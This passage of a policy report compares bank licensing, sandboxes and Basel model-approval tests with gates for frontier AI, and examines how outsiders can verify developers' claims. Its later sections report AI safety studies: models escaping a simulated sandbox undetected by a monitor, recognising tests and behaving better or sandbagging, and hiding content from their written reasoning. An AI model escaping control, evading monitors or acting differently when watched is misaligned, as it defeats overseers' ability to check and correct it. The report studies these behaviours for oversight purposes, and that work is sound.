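Closer control then continues for the bank's first three years:

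- Its core capital must equal at least 10 per cent of its assets, compared with a usual minimum of 4 per cent. With $95 million of core capital, it could hold $950 million of assets instead of almost $2.4 billion.
- It must give 60 days' notice of any significant change to its business plan, and wait for the OCC to state that it does not object.
- It needs the same clearance before it appoints a director or senior executive, including the heads of technology and information security.

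The OCC also required Revolut's bank to get separate clearance before offering each of four products: retail foreign exchange, currency forwards, card processing for merchants, and services to unrelated foreign banks. *Revolut wins US charter with limits on four products* (Lucy, 2026) reports that advisers considered this condition unlike those in other approvals. A frontier AI regulator could similarly license a developer and still require separate permission for its most dangerous models.

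A second agency controls deposit insurance, so one lenient agency cannot open an insured bank on its own. But a firm may spend months and millions of dollars satisfying one agency without knowing what the other will decide. The FDIC's *Revised Procedures for Processing Federal Deposit Insurance Applications* (2026) is meant to reduce that uncertainty. Since August, a firm that meets the relevant requirements should get a contingent authorisation within 120 days and full approval within the following 12 months. Morrison Foerster's *FDIC Announces New Deposit Insurance Application Process* notes that organisers will know more before they commit to hiring staff or raising capital.

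Outright refusal is as rare in the United States as in Britain. In the year to April 2026, the FDIC approved 14 applications for deposit insurance and denied none, and two firms withdrew theirs.

### Regulatory sandboxes

A regulatory sandbox lets a firm try a new financial product on a limited number of real customers while the regulator watches. The FCA opened the first well-known one in 2016. A firm that needs a licence gets one restricted to the test. It agrees with the FCA on how many customers it will serve, how long the test will last and how it will compensate anyone it harms.

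The early results looked good. In its *Regulatory Sandbox Lessons Learned Report* (2017), the FCA wrote that it had accepted 50 of the first 146 applicants, and that about 90 per cent of the firms in the first group had continued towards a wider launch. *Regulatory Sandboxes and Fintech Funding* (Cornelli, Doerr, Gambacorta and colleagues, 2020) found that firms that entered the sandbox raised 15 per cent more capital afterwards than firms that did not, and that their chance of raising any rose by 50 per cent.

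Selection could explain at least some of this. The FCA rejected two in three applicants and chose firms that were innovative and ready to test, qualities that investors also like. Comparing these firms with ones that the FCA accepted later would address part of the problem, since both groups passed the same selection. But it would not account for timing, because firms tend to apply just before a launch, when they would be looking for money anyway. Neither funding nor a launch shows that customers were safer. To find that out, a study would have to compare complaints, losses and failures among sandbox firms with those among similar firms that went straight to a full licence.

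The UK government now wants a similar stage for a wider range of firms. HM Treasury's *Creating a Provisional Licences Authorisation Regime* explains that some innovative start-ups struggle to meet every condition at once. A provisional licence from the FCA would let them do limited business under streamlined conditions while they worked towards full authorisation. The licence would last up to 18 months, according to Ashurst. It would not be available to banks or to firms whose activities were being regulated for the first time. The 2026 bill that shortens the decision deadlines would create the scheme.

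### Crypto firms

Licensing crypto firms is harder because many were already trading when the rules arrived. Since January 2020, UK law has required them to register with the FCA, which checks their owners, managers and defences against money laundering. Registration covers less than a bank licence and does not mean that customers' money is safe.

By January 2023, the FCA had dealt with 265 applications and registered 41 firms (15 per cent). It had rejected 29 applications (11 per cent) as incomplete or too poor to assess. In the other 195 cases (74 per cent), the FCA refused the firm or the firm withdrew. As with medical devices, some firms probably withdrew because they expected a refusal.

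The contrast with the PRA's record of no refusals probably reflects who applies more than which regulator is stricter. A would-be bank chooses when to apply, often after months of meetings, whereas existing crypto firms had to apply or stop operating, even if they weren't ready.

Regulators also had to decide what those firms could do in the meantime. The UK gave many of them temporary registration, which ended for most in March 2022. The European Union's Markets in Crypto-Assets Regulation began to require authorisation on 30 December 2024, but a firm that was already operating lawfully could continue until 1 July 2026, or until a national regulator accepted or refused its application, if that came sooner. Member states could shorten this period. The Netherlands allowed six months and France allowed the full 18.

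During a transitional period, existing firms may keep operating until they are refused approval or the period ends, while new firms must wait for approval. Without this period, customers of existing firms, including sound ones, would have been cut off on the first day, because regulators could not have assessed every firm at once. But a weak firm could keep taking customers for up to 18 months and had little reason to hurry its application. Lawmakers who required approval for frontier AI models would face the same choice about models that millions of people already used.

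### What a licence adds to product approval

Bank regulators look at a firm's owners, managers and capital because its customers depend on its ability to repay them years later. A bank with chaotic finances should not get a licence even if its savings account is good, though a device maker with chaotic finances can still get approval for a good device. New York will require large AI developers to file their owners' names, but its law sets no test of whether those owners are fit to run the company.

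The Bank of England's *Life as an authorised bank (without restrictions)* says a bank must also meet the Threshold Conditions and its capital requirements "at all times". A regulator that sees a problem can restrict new business, demand more capital or, in the end, withdraw the licence. A bank needs further permission for some activities, such as using its own risk model to calculate its capital requirements.

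Judging the firm makes sense when the danger comes from what the firm does after approval. An AI developer can change a model, remove a safeguard or start using the model internally without releasing anything new, and a gate at release would miss all of these.

Continuous supervision depends on regulators who notice problems and are willing to act. Closing a large bank hurts its customers, so a regulator may delay it. This is one reason regulators require banks to plan for their own closure. Firms can also sometimes change supervisors, as the American mortgage lender Countrywide did in 2007.

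### Does licensing protect incumbents?

Critics argue that licensing protects existing banks from competition. They can point to the collapse in new bank formation in the United States after the financial crisis. The yearly averages in this table come from the OCC's *De Novo Bank Charters* (2026), which covers national banks only:

| Period | Applications a year | Approvals a year |
|---|---|---|
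| 1990–2007 | 66 | 55 |
| 2008–2010 | 26 | 17 |
| 2011–2024 | 3.4 | 1.8 |
| 2025 | 18 | 7 |
| 2026, to 5 August | 22 so far | 14 so far |

The fall was mainly in applications, which dropped by about 95 per cent between the first period and the third. Firms may not have wanted to open banks, or they may have thought applying was hopeless. *Where Are All the New Banks?* (Adams and Gramlich, 2016) used data up to 2013 to separate the causes. It estimated that at least 75 per cent of the decline would have happened without any change in regulation, because low interest rates and a weak economy had made banking less profitable.

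That explanation looks incomplete, because the OCC received only six applications in 2022, five in 2023 and one in 2024, even though interest rates rose sharply in 2022 and 2023. Applications recovered in 2025, when regulators became more welcoming. In PYMNTS's *OCC Receives 40 New Bank Applications in 18 Months*, the Comptroller, Jonathan Gould, describes a deliberate effort to "reverse the decline". Demand from technology and crypto companies probably helped too, but the timing suggests that regulators' attitude affects who applies, even when the law stays much the same.

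Approved banks also take time to open. Only four new banks opened in the United States in 2025, down from six the year before, American Banker's *Will the slow pace of new bank formation pick up in 2026?* reports. Brandon Milhorn, head of the association of state bank supervisors, told the newspaper that lower capital costs would bring in more new banks. Revolut's conditions support his point, because a new bank that must hold 10 per cent capital competes with established banks that may hold less.

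New banks are riskier than established ones. The FDIC's *De Novo Banks* (2016) found that about 13 per cent of the banks founded between 2000 and 2008 had failed by 2015, compared with about 5 per cent of small established banks. Most depositors cannot judge a bank's finances, and because their deposits are insured they have little reason to try. The insurance fund, which other banks pay for, bears much of the cost when a weak bank fails. These risks justify stricter conditions for new banks, but not long delays or unclear standards, which keep out good applicants as well as bad ones.

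Mobilisation lets a firm get its licence before it has paid for everything a bank needs, though the final requirement is the same. It was meant to make entry easier, and followed a 2013 review of barriers to entry by the Bank of England and the regulator that preceded the PRA and the FCA. Even so, the PRA counted one new deposit-taker and 22 exits in 2025/26. Some exits will have been mergers or voluntary closures, and weak demand may explain part of the shortage of new banks. The PRA's satisfaction surveys can't show how much of the shortage is due to the entry requirements, because they go only to firms that already have a licence.

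## How much data must exist before a model may be used?

Before a supervisor lets a bank calculate its capital with its own risk model, the bank needs at least five years of data on how often borrowers default, and up to seven years for its other estimates. AI rules rarely set a minimum amount of data. US federal agencies must show that the data behind their most consequential AI systems suit the purpose, and many developers in the European Union will have a similar duty from December 2027, but neither rule specifies an amount. Governments also ask departments to score their own data management, but a low score doesn't restrict which models a department can use.

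### Permission to use an internal model

Regulators set a bank's minimum capital as a percentage of its risk-weighted assets, a total in which riskier loans count for more. By default, the bank takes the weights from a standardised method. The Basel Committee, which writes international banking standards for countries to adopt, lets a bank use its own risk estimates only if its supervisor approves. The safer a bank's loans appear, the less capital it needs, so it has a reason to underestimate the risk.

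For each loan, the bank estimates the chance that the borrower will default within a year, the amount the borrower would owe at default, and the share of that amount the bank would lose. Multiplying the three gives the expected loss. If a company has a 1 per cent chance of defaulting on €1 million and the bank would lose 40 per cent of it, the expected loss is €4,000 a year. A formula then uses the same estimates to set how much capital the bank needs for unusually bad years.

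The Basel Committee's *IRB approach* (IRB stands for "internal ratings-based") sets a minimum length of data for each estimate:

| Estimate | Loans to companies and governments | Retail loans |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of default | 5 years | 5 years |
| Share of the debt lost | 7 years | 5 years |
| Amount owed at default | 7 years | 5 years |

A bank can use outside data, or pool its records with other banks', if the borrowers are comparable. If relevant data go back further than the minimum, the bank must use the longer period, so it cannot pick the five years with the fewest defaults. The default data should include good and bad years. Suppose 0.5 per cent of a bank's borrowers default in each of four good years and 3 per cent in a recession year. The five-year average is 1 per cent, but a bank that left out the recession would estimate 0.5 per cent.

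A long record can still contain very little evidence. A bank that lends to 200 very safe companies for five years has 1,000 company-years of data, but it might see no defaults. If the true default rate were 0.3 per cent a year, the chance of seeing none would still be 5 per cent. The Basel Committee therefore requires banks to add a margin of conservatism to their estimates, and a larger margin where the data are worse.

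To qualify, the bank must also have used a broadly compliant rating system for at least three years. If it wants to use its own estimates of losses and amounts owed, it needs three years' experience with those too. The ratings must play an essential role in decisions such as whom to lend to, and a system built only to qualify for the permission does not count. This gives the supervisor a record of how the model performed when the bank's own money depended on it, before the model affects the bank's capital requirement.

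The bank must satisfy its supervisor that the model predicts well, including on data that the bank did not use to build it, and that those data represent its actual borrowers. Buying the model from a vendor that keeps its methods secret does not excuse missing documentation.

A bank without permission to use its own model uses the standardised method. For loans to companies, governments and other banks, a bank that can estimate the chance of default but does not meet the requirements for the other two estimates uses the supervisor's figures for those two. In either case the bank has to hold more capital but can keep lending, which makes it easier for a supervisor to refuse permission. A regulator of frontier AI would have a similar option if a developer could keep offering an older model while it gathered evidence on a new one.

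Permission also depends on continued compliance. A bank that no longer complies must either agree a plan with its supervisor to correct this or show that the effect on risk is immaterial. In the meantime, the supervisor may require extra capital.

### Tests of market-risk models

Banks can also get permission to model market risk, the danger of losses when prices move. A trading desk (a group of traders who handle related positions) can lose this permission if it fails a numerical test. By contrast, OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group considers all the evidence before it decides what a high test score means.

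The Basel Committee's *Internal models approach* sets one test for each risk factor in a bank's model, meaning each market price or rate that affects the value of the bank's positions. The bank needs real prices for that factor either on at least 24 days a year, with at least four in every 90-day period, or on at least 100 days in the past 12 months. A real price can come from a trade or from a quote that commits a dealer to buy or sell, but not from the bank's own valuation.

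A bond that trades twice a month passes, but one that trades on 60 days between January and June and then stops will fail by December, because it has fewer than 100 prices and a long gap. The bank must then leave the second bond's risk factor out of its main model and hold capital against it separately.

The count of real prices shows that a market exists, but not that the bank's model uses good data. Once a factor has passed, the bank may set up its model with different data, which the supervisor can still reject. The test also discourages detailed models, because dividing bonds into narrower ranges of maturity leaves fewer real prices in each range, even though it may help the model follow prices more closely.

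Another chapter of the Basel Committee's *Internal models approach* sets a test of whether the risk model leaves out anything important. For each of the last 250 trading days, the bank compares the desk's profit or loss in the risk model with the figure from its traders' pricing systems. Both figures assume that the desk kept the previous day's positions unchanged, so trades made during the day don't affect the result.

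Two statistics measure how well the figures agree:

- The Spearman correlation shows whether the two methods rank the days in the same order, from worst loss to best profit. It should be above 0.80, and a desk below 0.70 fails.
- The Kolmogorov-Smirnov statistic compares the spread of results. For any amount of profit, each method puts some share of the days below it. The largest difference between the two shares should be under 0.09, and a desk above 0.12 fails.

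The test needs both statistics. A model that halved every profit and loss would still rank the days perfectly, so its correlation would be 1. But if the true results followed a bell curve, the second statistic would be about 0.16, and the desk would fail.

A desk that fails has to use the standardised method. A desk that scores between passing and failing keeps its permission but incurs a capital surcharge. To regain permission, a failed desk has to reach the passing scores and have an acceptable backtesting record for the past 12 months. The whole bank loses its eligibility if its qualifying desks account for less than 10 per cent of its capital requirement for market risk.

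### The backtest

Backtesting compares the model's forecasts with what happened. Each day, the model forecasts a loss that the bank should exceed on only one day in 100. A day with a larger loss is an exception. If the bank cannot calculate the actual loss or the forecast for a day, that day also counts as an exception, so missing data count against the bank.

An accurate model should produce 250 × 0.01 = 2.5 exceptions in 250 trading days, but chance will produce more in some years and fewer in others. If exceptions are independent and each day has a probability p of one, the chance of exactly k exceptions is

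P(k) = C(250, k) × p^k × (1 − p)^(250 − k),

where C(250, k) is the number of ways to choose k days out of 250. For p = 0.01, the chances of 0, 1, 2, 3 and 4 exceptions are 8.1, 20.5, 25.7, 21.5 and 13.4 per cent. They add up to 89.2 per cent, so an accurate model shows five or more exceptions in 10.8 per cent of years.

A model that covers only 97 per cent of days would produce 7.5 exceptions on average, three times as many as an accurate model. With p = 0.03, the same formula gives a 12.8 per cent chance of four or fewer. A rule that rejected every model with at least five exceptions would therefore reject about one in nine accurate models and accept about one in eight models with 97 per cent coverage.

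No other cut-off avoids the problem, as these figures from the Basel Committee's *Guidance on use of the internal models approach* show:

| Reject the model at | Accurate models rejected | 98% models accepted | 97% models accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 or more exceptions | 45.7% | 12.2% | 1.9% |
| 5 or more | 10.8% | 43.9% | 12.8% |
| 7 or more | 1.4% | 76.4% | 37.5% |
| 10 or more | under 0.1% | 97.0% | 77.9% |

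More data would make it easier to tell accurate models from inaccurate ones. Over 1,000 trading days, an accurate model should produce 10 exceptions, and a 97 per cent model should produce 30. With a cut-off of 18, either model would be misclassified only around 1 per cent of the time. But 1,000 trading days take four years, during which the bank could go on using a bad model. By the end, the early results might come from market conditions that no longer exist.

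The Basel Committee instead divides the results for the whole bank into three zones. Up to four exceptions have no consequence. From five to nine, the supervisor can ask for more information, and the multiplier on the model's capital figure rises from 1.5 to between 1.7 and 1.92. At ten or more, the multiplier rises to 2, and the supervisor may withdraw permission to use the model. A bank with an accurate model and an unlucky year might therefore have to hold 13 per cent more capital against market risk, but it would keep permission to use the model. Graduated consequences suit AI tests that give uncertain results, because a developer could restrict a model more as the evidence against it gets stronger.

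A single desk automatically moves to the standardised method if it has more than 12 exceptions in a year at the 99 per cent level, or more than 30 at the 97.5 per cent level. An accurate model will almost never exceed the 12-exception limit, but many bad models will also stay within it. For example, a model that covers only 95 per cent of days has about a 52 per cent chance of doing so.

These calculations assume that one day's exception does not make another more likely. In practice, exceptions tend to cluster in a crisis, when many banks' models can fail together. The Basel Committee allows supervisors, in extraordinary circumstances, to let the desks keep their permission while they update their models. Without this allowance, the rule could raise capital requirements across the industry just as banks were losing money, but the allowance can also keep bad models in use when they do the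 most harm.

### The European Central Bank's review

A model can meet the requirements once and later become unreliable. In 2016, the European Central Bank (ECB) began to examine the internal models in use at the largest banks in the euro area, which it supervises. The ECB's *Targeted Review of Internal Models* (2021) covers 200 on-site investigations at 65 banks. Supervisors recorded more than 5,800 shortcomings and rated about 30 per cent of them severe.

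The ECB followed up with 253 decisions, of which 74 per cent restricted or modified the use of a model. A restriction might bar the bank from using the model for some loans, or require it to use a more cautious estimate. The ECB gave many banks more than a year to correct a shortcoming, but acted at once if the shortcoming led to too little capital. It concluded that the banks could keep using internal models under these conditions.

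The restrictions and the model changes that the ECB approved during the review added about €275 billion, or 12 per cent, to the risk-weighted assets measured with the investigated models. The banks' main capital ratio, which is their highest-quality capital divided by risk-weighted assets, fell by 0.71 percentage points on average. The ratio of a bank with €14 billion of such capital would fall by about as much if its risk-weighted assets rose from €100 billion to €105 billion.

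The 12 per cent is good evidence that the gate was binding, but weaker evidence of how wrong the models were, because it measures what supervisors required rather than how the banks' later losses compared with their forecasts. The ECB also acknowledges that some shortcomings arose because national supervisors had interpreted the rules differently or given unclear guidance. For credit risk, it chose the models that mattered most, so its results may not be typical of the rest.

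Data were a recurring problem. Every credit-risk investigation included a review of data quality, and the ECB found weaknesses in how banks monitored their data and assigned responsibility for them. The data problem was greatest for loans to borrowers who rarely default, such as large companies, because banks had few defaults of their own to learn from and some could not find representative data elsewhere. In 96 per cent of the investigations of models for these loans, supervisors made at least one severe finding about the estimates of default or loss.

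For some of these loans, the final Basel standards no longer let banks use their own estimates of the share of the debt they would lose in a default. In effect, regulators decided that banks should not model losses they have rarely observed. Frontier AI developers have even less data, because most of the catastrophes their safety frameworks cover have never produced a loss record. Requiring a minimum number of years of data would not solve this, so developers have to rely on tests of what an AI model could do.

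### Data-maturity assessments

Data maturity is how complete, reliable and well managed an organisation's data are for a given use. Several governments have tools to measure it, but these tools assess the organisation as a whole rather than whether its data suit a particular model.

The UK government's *Data Maturity Assessment for Government*, updated in July 2026, covers ten topics, including data skills, security, ethics and knowing what data the organisation holds. Staff place the organisation on one of five levels, from "Beginning" to "Mastering". For example, when handling mistakes, an organisation at the lowest level leaves each team to solve its data problems alone, while one at the highest shares the lessons inside and outside the organisation. Handling mistakes is one of 97 rows in the full version, according to the Central Digital and Data Office's *Delivering the Data Maturity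 Assessment*. The results form a grid with no overall score, which managers use to decide what to improve first.

According to CDDO's *Data Maturity Assessment for Government*, a UK government standard says that organisations in its scope should assess themselves regularly. Australia requires every government agency to complete an assessment every two years, under the Australian Department of Finance's *Data Maturity Assessment Tool Guide* (2026). The Australian tool has seven focus areas and six levels and gives an overall score, but agencies score themselves. Neither country makes the use of a model conditional on the result.

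This freedom probably makes the answers more honest. A department that needed level 3 before it could buy an AI system would have a strong reason to award itself level 3. An outside assessor could reduce that problem, but the score might still be misleading. A housing department could score highly because it keeps excellent records of rents and repairs, yet have almost no data on why tenants fall into arrears, which a model that predicts arrears would need.

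A pass mark would make sense only if organisations with low scores failed more often with AI. Consultancies often claim that they do, and this is plausible, since a model trained on bad records will learn the errors in them. But these consultancies may also sell the remedy. Surveys that ask managers why a project failed are weak evidence for the claim, because managers may prefer to blame the data rather than their own planning. Organisations with poor data may also have less money and fewer skilled staff, either of which could cause a project to fail.

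A better study would score organisations before their projects began, compare those with similar budgets and staff, and follow every project, including the successful ones. Australia's compulsory scores could make this possible if its government also recorded how each agency's AI projects turned out. Any pass mark would be a guess until someone shows at which score the risk of failure rises.

### High-impact AI in US federal agencies

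The US government requires its agencies to assess the data behind each high-impact use of AI. Vought (2025) set this rule as director of the Office of Management and Budget, the White House's budget office, in the memorandum *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust* (M-25-21). The memorandum treats a use as high-impact if the AI's output is a principal basis for decisions that significantly affect people's rights or safety. It does not cover national security systems.

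An agency has to test such a system and write an impact assessment before deploying it. In the assessment, the agency must summarise the data used to design, train, test and operate the system, explain how the developer collected and prepared them, and judge whether they suit the purpose. Someone at the agency who did not work on the system reviews the assessment, and the official who accepts the risk signs it. After deployment, the agency has to monitor the system, train its operators and give people a way to appeal.

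The memorandum sets no minimum amount of data. An agency that buys a commercial system may not have access to the training data. In that case, it can test the system by sending it queries, or give the vendor test data and look at the results. These tests can show how the system performs on the cases tested, but they may miss people or situations that were rare in both the training data and the test.

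An agency must safely discontinue a high-impact use that does not meet the requirements. There are two main exceptions:

- A pilot is exempt if it is limited in scale and duration and the agency's Chief AI Officer certifies it. The memorandum gives no figure for either limit, whereas a new British bank in mobilisation may hold only £50,000 of deposits.
- The Chief AI Officer can waive a requirement that would increase risk overall or create an unacceptable obstacle to critical operations. The officer must give written reasons, report the waiver to OMB within 30 days and certify each year that it is still valid. The agency also has to publish a summary.

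Here, an official of the agency that wants to use the system decides whether to grant a waiver, whereas a bank cannot grant itself a waiver from the Basel data rules. Publication is the main check on the official.

Agencies had until 3 April 2026 to comply. FedScoop contacted 28 of them and reported the results in *AI risk management deadline hits federal agencies. Not all were ready*. The Department of Veterans Affairs filled in the compliance fields for its 90 deployed high-impact uses and withdrew or retired four others. The Department of Labor had paused or discontinued any use that fell short. The rule seems to have stopped some uses, although the public records do not show how many the agencies would have dropped anyway.

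Other agencies reclassified systems as not high-impact, which exempted them. The Department of Energy did this with two Microsoft Copilot products, and the Environmental Protection Agency did it with a records system. These decisions may be correct, since an office assistant need not be the main basis for any decision about a person, but reclassifying a system is also the easiest way to avoid the requirements.

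The Environmental Protection Agency's only deployed high-impact use still did not meet all the requirements, and NASA had not finished the independent review of its own. Five departments, including Justice and Homeland Security, had published no update and did not respond to FedScoop. FedScoop found only one waiver in use, so agencies hardly needed the formal exception. The rule strictly requires agencies to discontinue noncompliant uses, but it relies on each agency to classify its own systems and act on the result.

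### Article 10 of the EU AI Act

Article 10 of the EU's AI Act sets data requirements for high-risk AI systems, which include many of those used in hiring, education, credit assessment and law enforcement. They cover the data used for training, validation (comparing and adjusting versions of a model) and final testing. Davenport (2025), who leads the European standards group that works on data for AI, quotes the main requirement in *CEN–CENELEC JTC21 and the EU AI Act*. The data must be relevant and "sufficiently representative", and "to the best extent possible" complete and free of errors, given the system's purpose.

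The qualifications matter because no large data set is free of errors. The official summary on the European Commission's *Article 10* page leaves them out and describes the data as "free of errors", which makes the duty sound stricter than it is.

Developers must also assess the "availability, quantity and suitability" of the data they need, according to the text reproduced on activeMind.legal. They must look for biases that could harm people or lead to unlawful discrimination, and identify any gaps that prevent compliance. The article does not specify how much data is enough.

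A fixed minimum would be hard to choose, because a large dataset can still include too few people from a group that matters. For example, a developer might test hiring software on 10,000 applications from qualified people, only 100 of whom are over 60. If the software wrongly rejects 20 per cent of each age group, the 95 per cent confidence interval is about 19 to 21 per cent for the 9,900 younger applicants, but about 13 to 29 per cent for the older ones. The software could therefore be treating older applicants much worse than the test suggests. The developer could narrow that range by testing another 1,000 applications from people over 60, but not by adding 10,000 from younger people.

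A flexible standard can deal with cases like this, but it leaves more to the judgment of the person who applies it. For most stand-alone systems, the Act lets developers assess their own compliance before sale. A developer who wanted to launch quickly could decide that 100 older applicants were "sufficiently representative", and a regulator who disagreed would have to make the case afterwards. The Basel rules avoid part of that argument by requiring both a minimum number of years of data and evidence that the data are representative.

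These duties were due to start on 2 August 2026. Six days earlier, an amendment known as the AI Omnibus came into force and postponed them, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*. They will now start on 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems. For AI built into products such as medical devices and machinery, they will start on 2 August 2028, according to Leaseurope, which represents leasing companies. Developers of stand-alone systems gain 16 months to find and fix gaps in their data, but until then Article 10 will not protect the people those systems assess.

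When the duties apply, some banks may have to meet both kinds of rule with the same model. The National Law Review lists credit assessment among the stand-alone uses, and the Basel Committee requires a bank's internal ratings to play an essential role in its lending decisions. A bank that rates consumers with an AI model would need at least five years of data to use those ratings in its capital calculation. It would also need sufficiently representative data to use them to turn down an applicant, though that rule sets no minimum number of years.

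## How can outsiders check that a requirement has been met?

An outsider checking a gate for a frontier AI model may have to examine three claims by the developer: that the model's capability is below the threshold, that a safeguard works, and that staff followed the promised process. Evidence for one claim does little to support the others. A developer can follow its process exactly and still miss a dangerous capability because its tests are poor. Evidence that a model is harmless also doesn't show that the developer ran all the tests it promised.

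The invented company in the first section made all three claims. An outsider would have to run the model to check that it completed 14 of the 40 staged break-ins, and would have to test the safeguards by attacking the product that customers will use. The outsider would need dated records, but not access to the model, to check that the company restarted the 500 hours after the first team broke through.

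### What access each claim needs

| Claim | Access the outsider needs | Risk without it |
|---|---|---|
| The capability is below the threshold | A version of the model that almost never refuses, its written reasoning, good supporting software and enough time | Refusals hide what the model can do |
| The safeguard works | The system that customers or staff will use, permission to attack it, and records of earlier attacks | The outsider tests a system that differs from the real one |
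| The company followed its process | Dated test records, every version of the rule, minutes of decisions and private interviews with staff | The company shows only the records that suit it |

Outsiders need other evidence to check some thresholds. Anthropic's threshold for automated research, for example, depends partly on the pace of progress across many models, so an outsider needs the company's internal figures on progress, staff and computing power.

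METR has done much of the outside checking in AI so far. Its work before the release of Claude Mythos 5.1 addressed the first claim. METR could query the model and read its reasoning for ten business days (METR, 2026). It ran a few of its own tests, including an open-ended research task and a contest to train a small language model quickly. But it relied mainly on information Anthropic provided through scores on 212 benchmarks, answers to a questionnaire and an interview with one employee. METR could interpret the scores itself, but it could not have repeated most of the tests in ten business days.

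For the second claim, outsiders have attacked the systems that companies use to monitor their own AI agents. METR's *Updates* lists two such exercises in 2026, each three weeks long. In the first, a METR employee tested part of Anthropic's monitoring. In the second, one employee each from METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, tested OpenAI's. Both uncovered new vulnerabilities. One successful attack is enough to prove that a safeguard can fail, but if every attack had failed for three weeks, a longer exercise might still have succeeded.

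The third claim has had the least outside scrutiny, though METR came close to examining it when it reviewed Anthropic's February Risk Report. According to METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026), Anthropic relied mainly on a survey of 16 of its staff to argue that the risk from its models automating research was very low. METR found that Anthropic had counted one missing answer, 6 per cent of the total, as a "no".

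METR still agreed that the risk was very low, but it based this on evidence that had appeared since the model's release. With the Risk Report alone, it would probably have disagreed. A developer should not pass a deployment gate if its evidence is inadequate, even if its conclusion is correct.

### What a clean test can prove

Suppose that outside testers make n independent attempts to get past a safeguard and none succeeds. If each attempt had a probability p of success, the chance of such a clean result would be (1 − p)^n. The 95 per cent upper bound is the value of p that makes this chance 5 per cent:

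(1 − p)^n = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n.

The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is almost exactly −3. After 300 trials without a failure, the upper bound is 3/300, or 1 per cent. A safeguard that lets through one attack in 100 would have about a 5 per cent chance of passing all 300 trials.

If users later made 10,000 attempts, up to 100 could succeed without contradicting the test. That might be acceptable for a filter against insults, but one success could be too many if the danger is a biological weapon. To lower the bound to one in 10,000, the testers would need 30,000 trials without a successful attack. A single success among 300 trials raises the bound to about 1.6 per cent, and the testers would then need about 475 trials in total, with no further success, to bring it back to 1 per cent.

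The same formula applies to dangerous capabilities. If a model fails a task 300 times in a row, its true success rate could still be as high as 1 in 100, and someone with a stolen copy could keep trying.

### Why AI tests prove less

The formula assumes that the testers are as good as the attackers they imitate. In AI they may not be, because drawing out a model's full abilities takes skill, software and time. Let e be the share of a determined attacker's successes that the testers would also have achieved. Then n clean trials limit the attacker's success rate only to about 3/(e × n). If e is one in five, 300 clean trials limit the rate to about 5 per cent, rather than 1 per cent. Nobody knows e in advance, and if the testers lack some essential trick, e may be zero, in which case more trials do not help.

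Reading a model's written reasoning helps testers judge what it can do, but some models now need to write less of it. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests models before release, measured how hard a mathematics problem models could solve without writing out any steps. The Chinese news site ifeng (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra solved problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes, while the best earlier model managed only six-minute problems. Newer models were also better at leaving specified content out of their reasoning when AISI told them to, though they struggled to keep this up over tens of thousands of words. AISI gave no figures on how often models do this in ordinary use.

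The test cases may also be unlike the real ones. The 3/n bound assumes independent trials, but a tester might write 300 attacks by taking 30 ideas and rewording each ten times. If all ten versions of an idea tend to fail together, the test has only about 30 independent trials, and the bound is nearly 10 per cent. Real attackers also look for the weakest point rather than choosing methods at random, and once one finds a way through, others can copy it.

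Another AISI experiment shows how much a result can depend on the cases chosen. The testers told models to escape from a simulated sandbox, an environment that restricts what a model can do, while a monitor checked the models' actions but not their reasoning. In the weakest sandbox, Claude Mythos 5.2 escaped undetected in 45 per cent of its attempts, compared with less than 15 per cent for earlier models. It refused to try in 64 per cent of runs, so it escaped undetected in about 16 per cent of all runs. Where escape needed the most complex actions, the monitor caught almost every attempt. AISI tested a pre-release version with its protections switched off, so these figures are not escape rates for the product customers use.

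#### Evaluation awareness

A model may recognise that it is being tested, which is called evaluation awareness. This can make a result unrepresentative even when the tester has good methods and realistic cases. It matters most in tests of how a model chooses to behave, since a model that suspects a test may act better than it otherwise would. It could also deliberately do worse in a test of dangerous skills.

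AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2 December 2026) reports that, in a test before its release, a version of Claude Mythos 5.2 considered in 96 per cent of cases that it might be in an alignment evaluation, a test of whether a model behaves as its developers intend. Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) write in the accompanying technical report, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, that many of the properties that let overseers catch a misbehaving AI agent are weakening, some faster than they expected.

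In the worst case, a model behaves perfectly whenever it suspects a test, so only trials in which it doesn't suspect one are evidence of how it usually behaves. Of 300 trials without misbehaviour, only 12 (4 per cent) would then count, and the upper bound on the rate of misbehaviour in ordinary use would be about 22 per cent rather than 1 per cent.

AISI's figure does not establish that the problem is this serious. A model can consider that it may be in a test, then decide that it probably isn't or behave the same way regardless. The figure also needs to be compared with ordinary use, because a model that suspected a test just as often when doing real work might behave just as well there.

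Other developers have this problem too. AIAIAI.FYI's *OpenAI says newer models increasingly detect safety tests and adapt their answers* (2026) reports that OpenAI supplements its fixed tests by monitoring models during training and internal use, and by using AI agents to look for misbehaviour. Test designers can also remove clues that reveal a test, such as a simulated tool that returns inconsistent data. Outsiders can do little of this without the company's help, because the company holds the records of real use that would make a test realistic, so better tests of behaviour require giving outsiders more access.

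### METR's review of Anthropic's Risk Report

METR had much more access when it examined whether Anthropic had reached its threshold for automated research. A doubling of the pace of AI progress can trigger that threshold. On 5 November, METR published a review of the relevant section of Anthropic's August Risk Report and, in a separate document, its own estimate of how much AI progress had accelerated.

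METR staff worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October, the equivalent of about two and a half people working full-time. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), they held about 15 interviews and studied internal data on test scores, computing power, staff numbers and AI use. They also read the private version of the Risk Report. METR took no payment, but Anthropic gave it free use of its models, mostly for data analysis.

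METR chose its own methods and reached its own conclusions. Brinsa (2026) writes in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* that METR got more access than it expected, although Anthropic could decline individual requests. METR saw test scores for unreleased models but did not request or receive access to the models. It could question what the scores meant, but it largely trusted Anthropic's measurements.

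#### The 1.97 factor

The public Risk Report put the acceleration at less than a factor of 2. METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one of the leading indicators in the private version. The public wording would also fit a factor of 1.2, and METR suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative.

Anthropic had been more candid in the private version. According to Brinsa, it gave a central estimate just below 2 there and said the true figure could plausibly be above 2. Anthropic also thought its estimate was more likely to be too high than too low, which is a reason to be less suspicious of the public wording. But a reader of the public version could not have known how close the company was to its own threshold.

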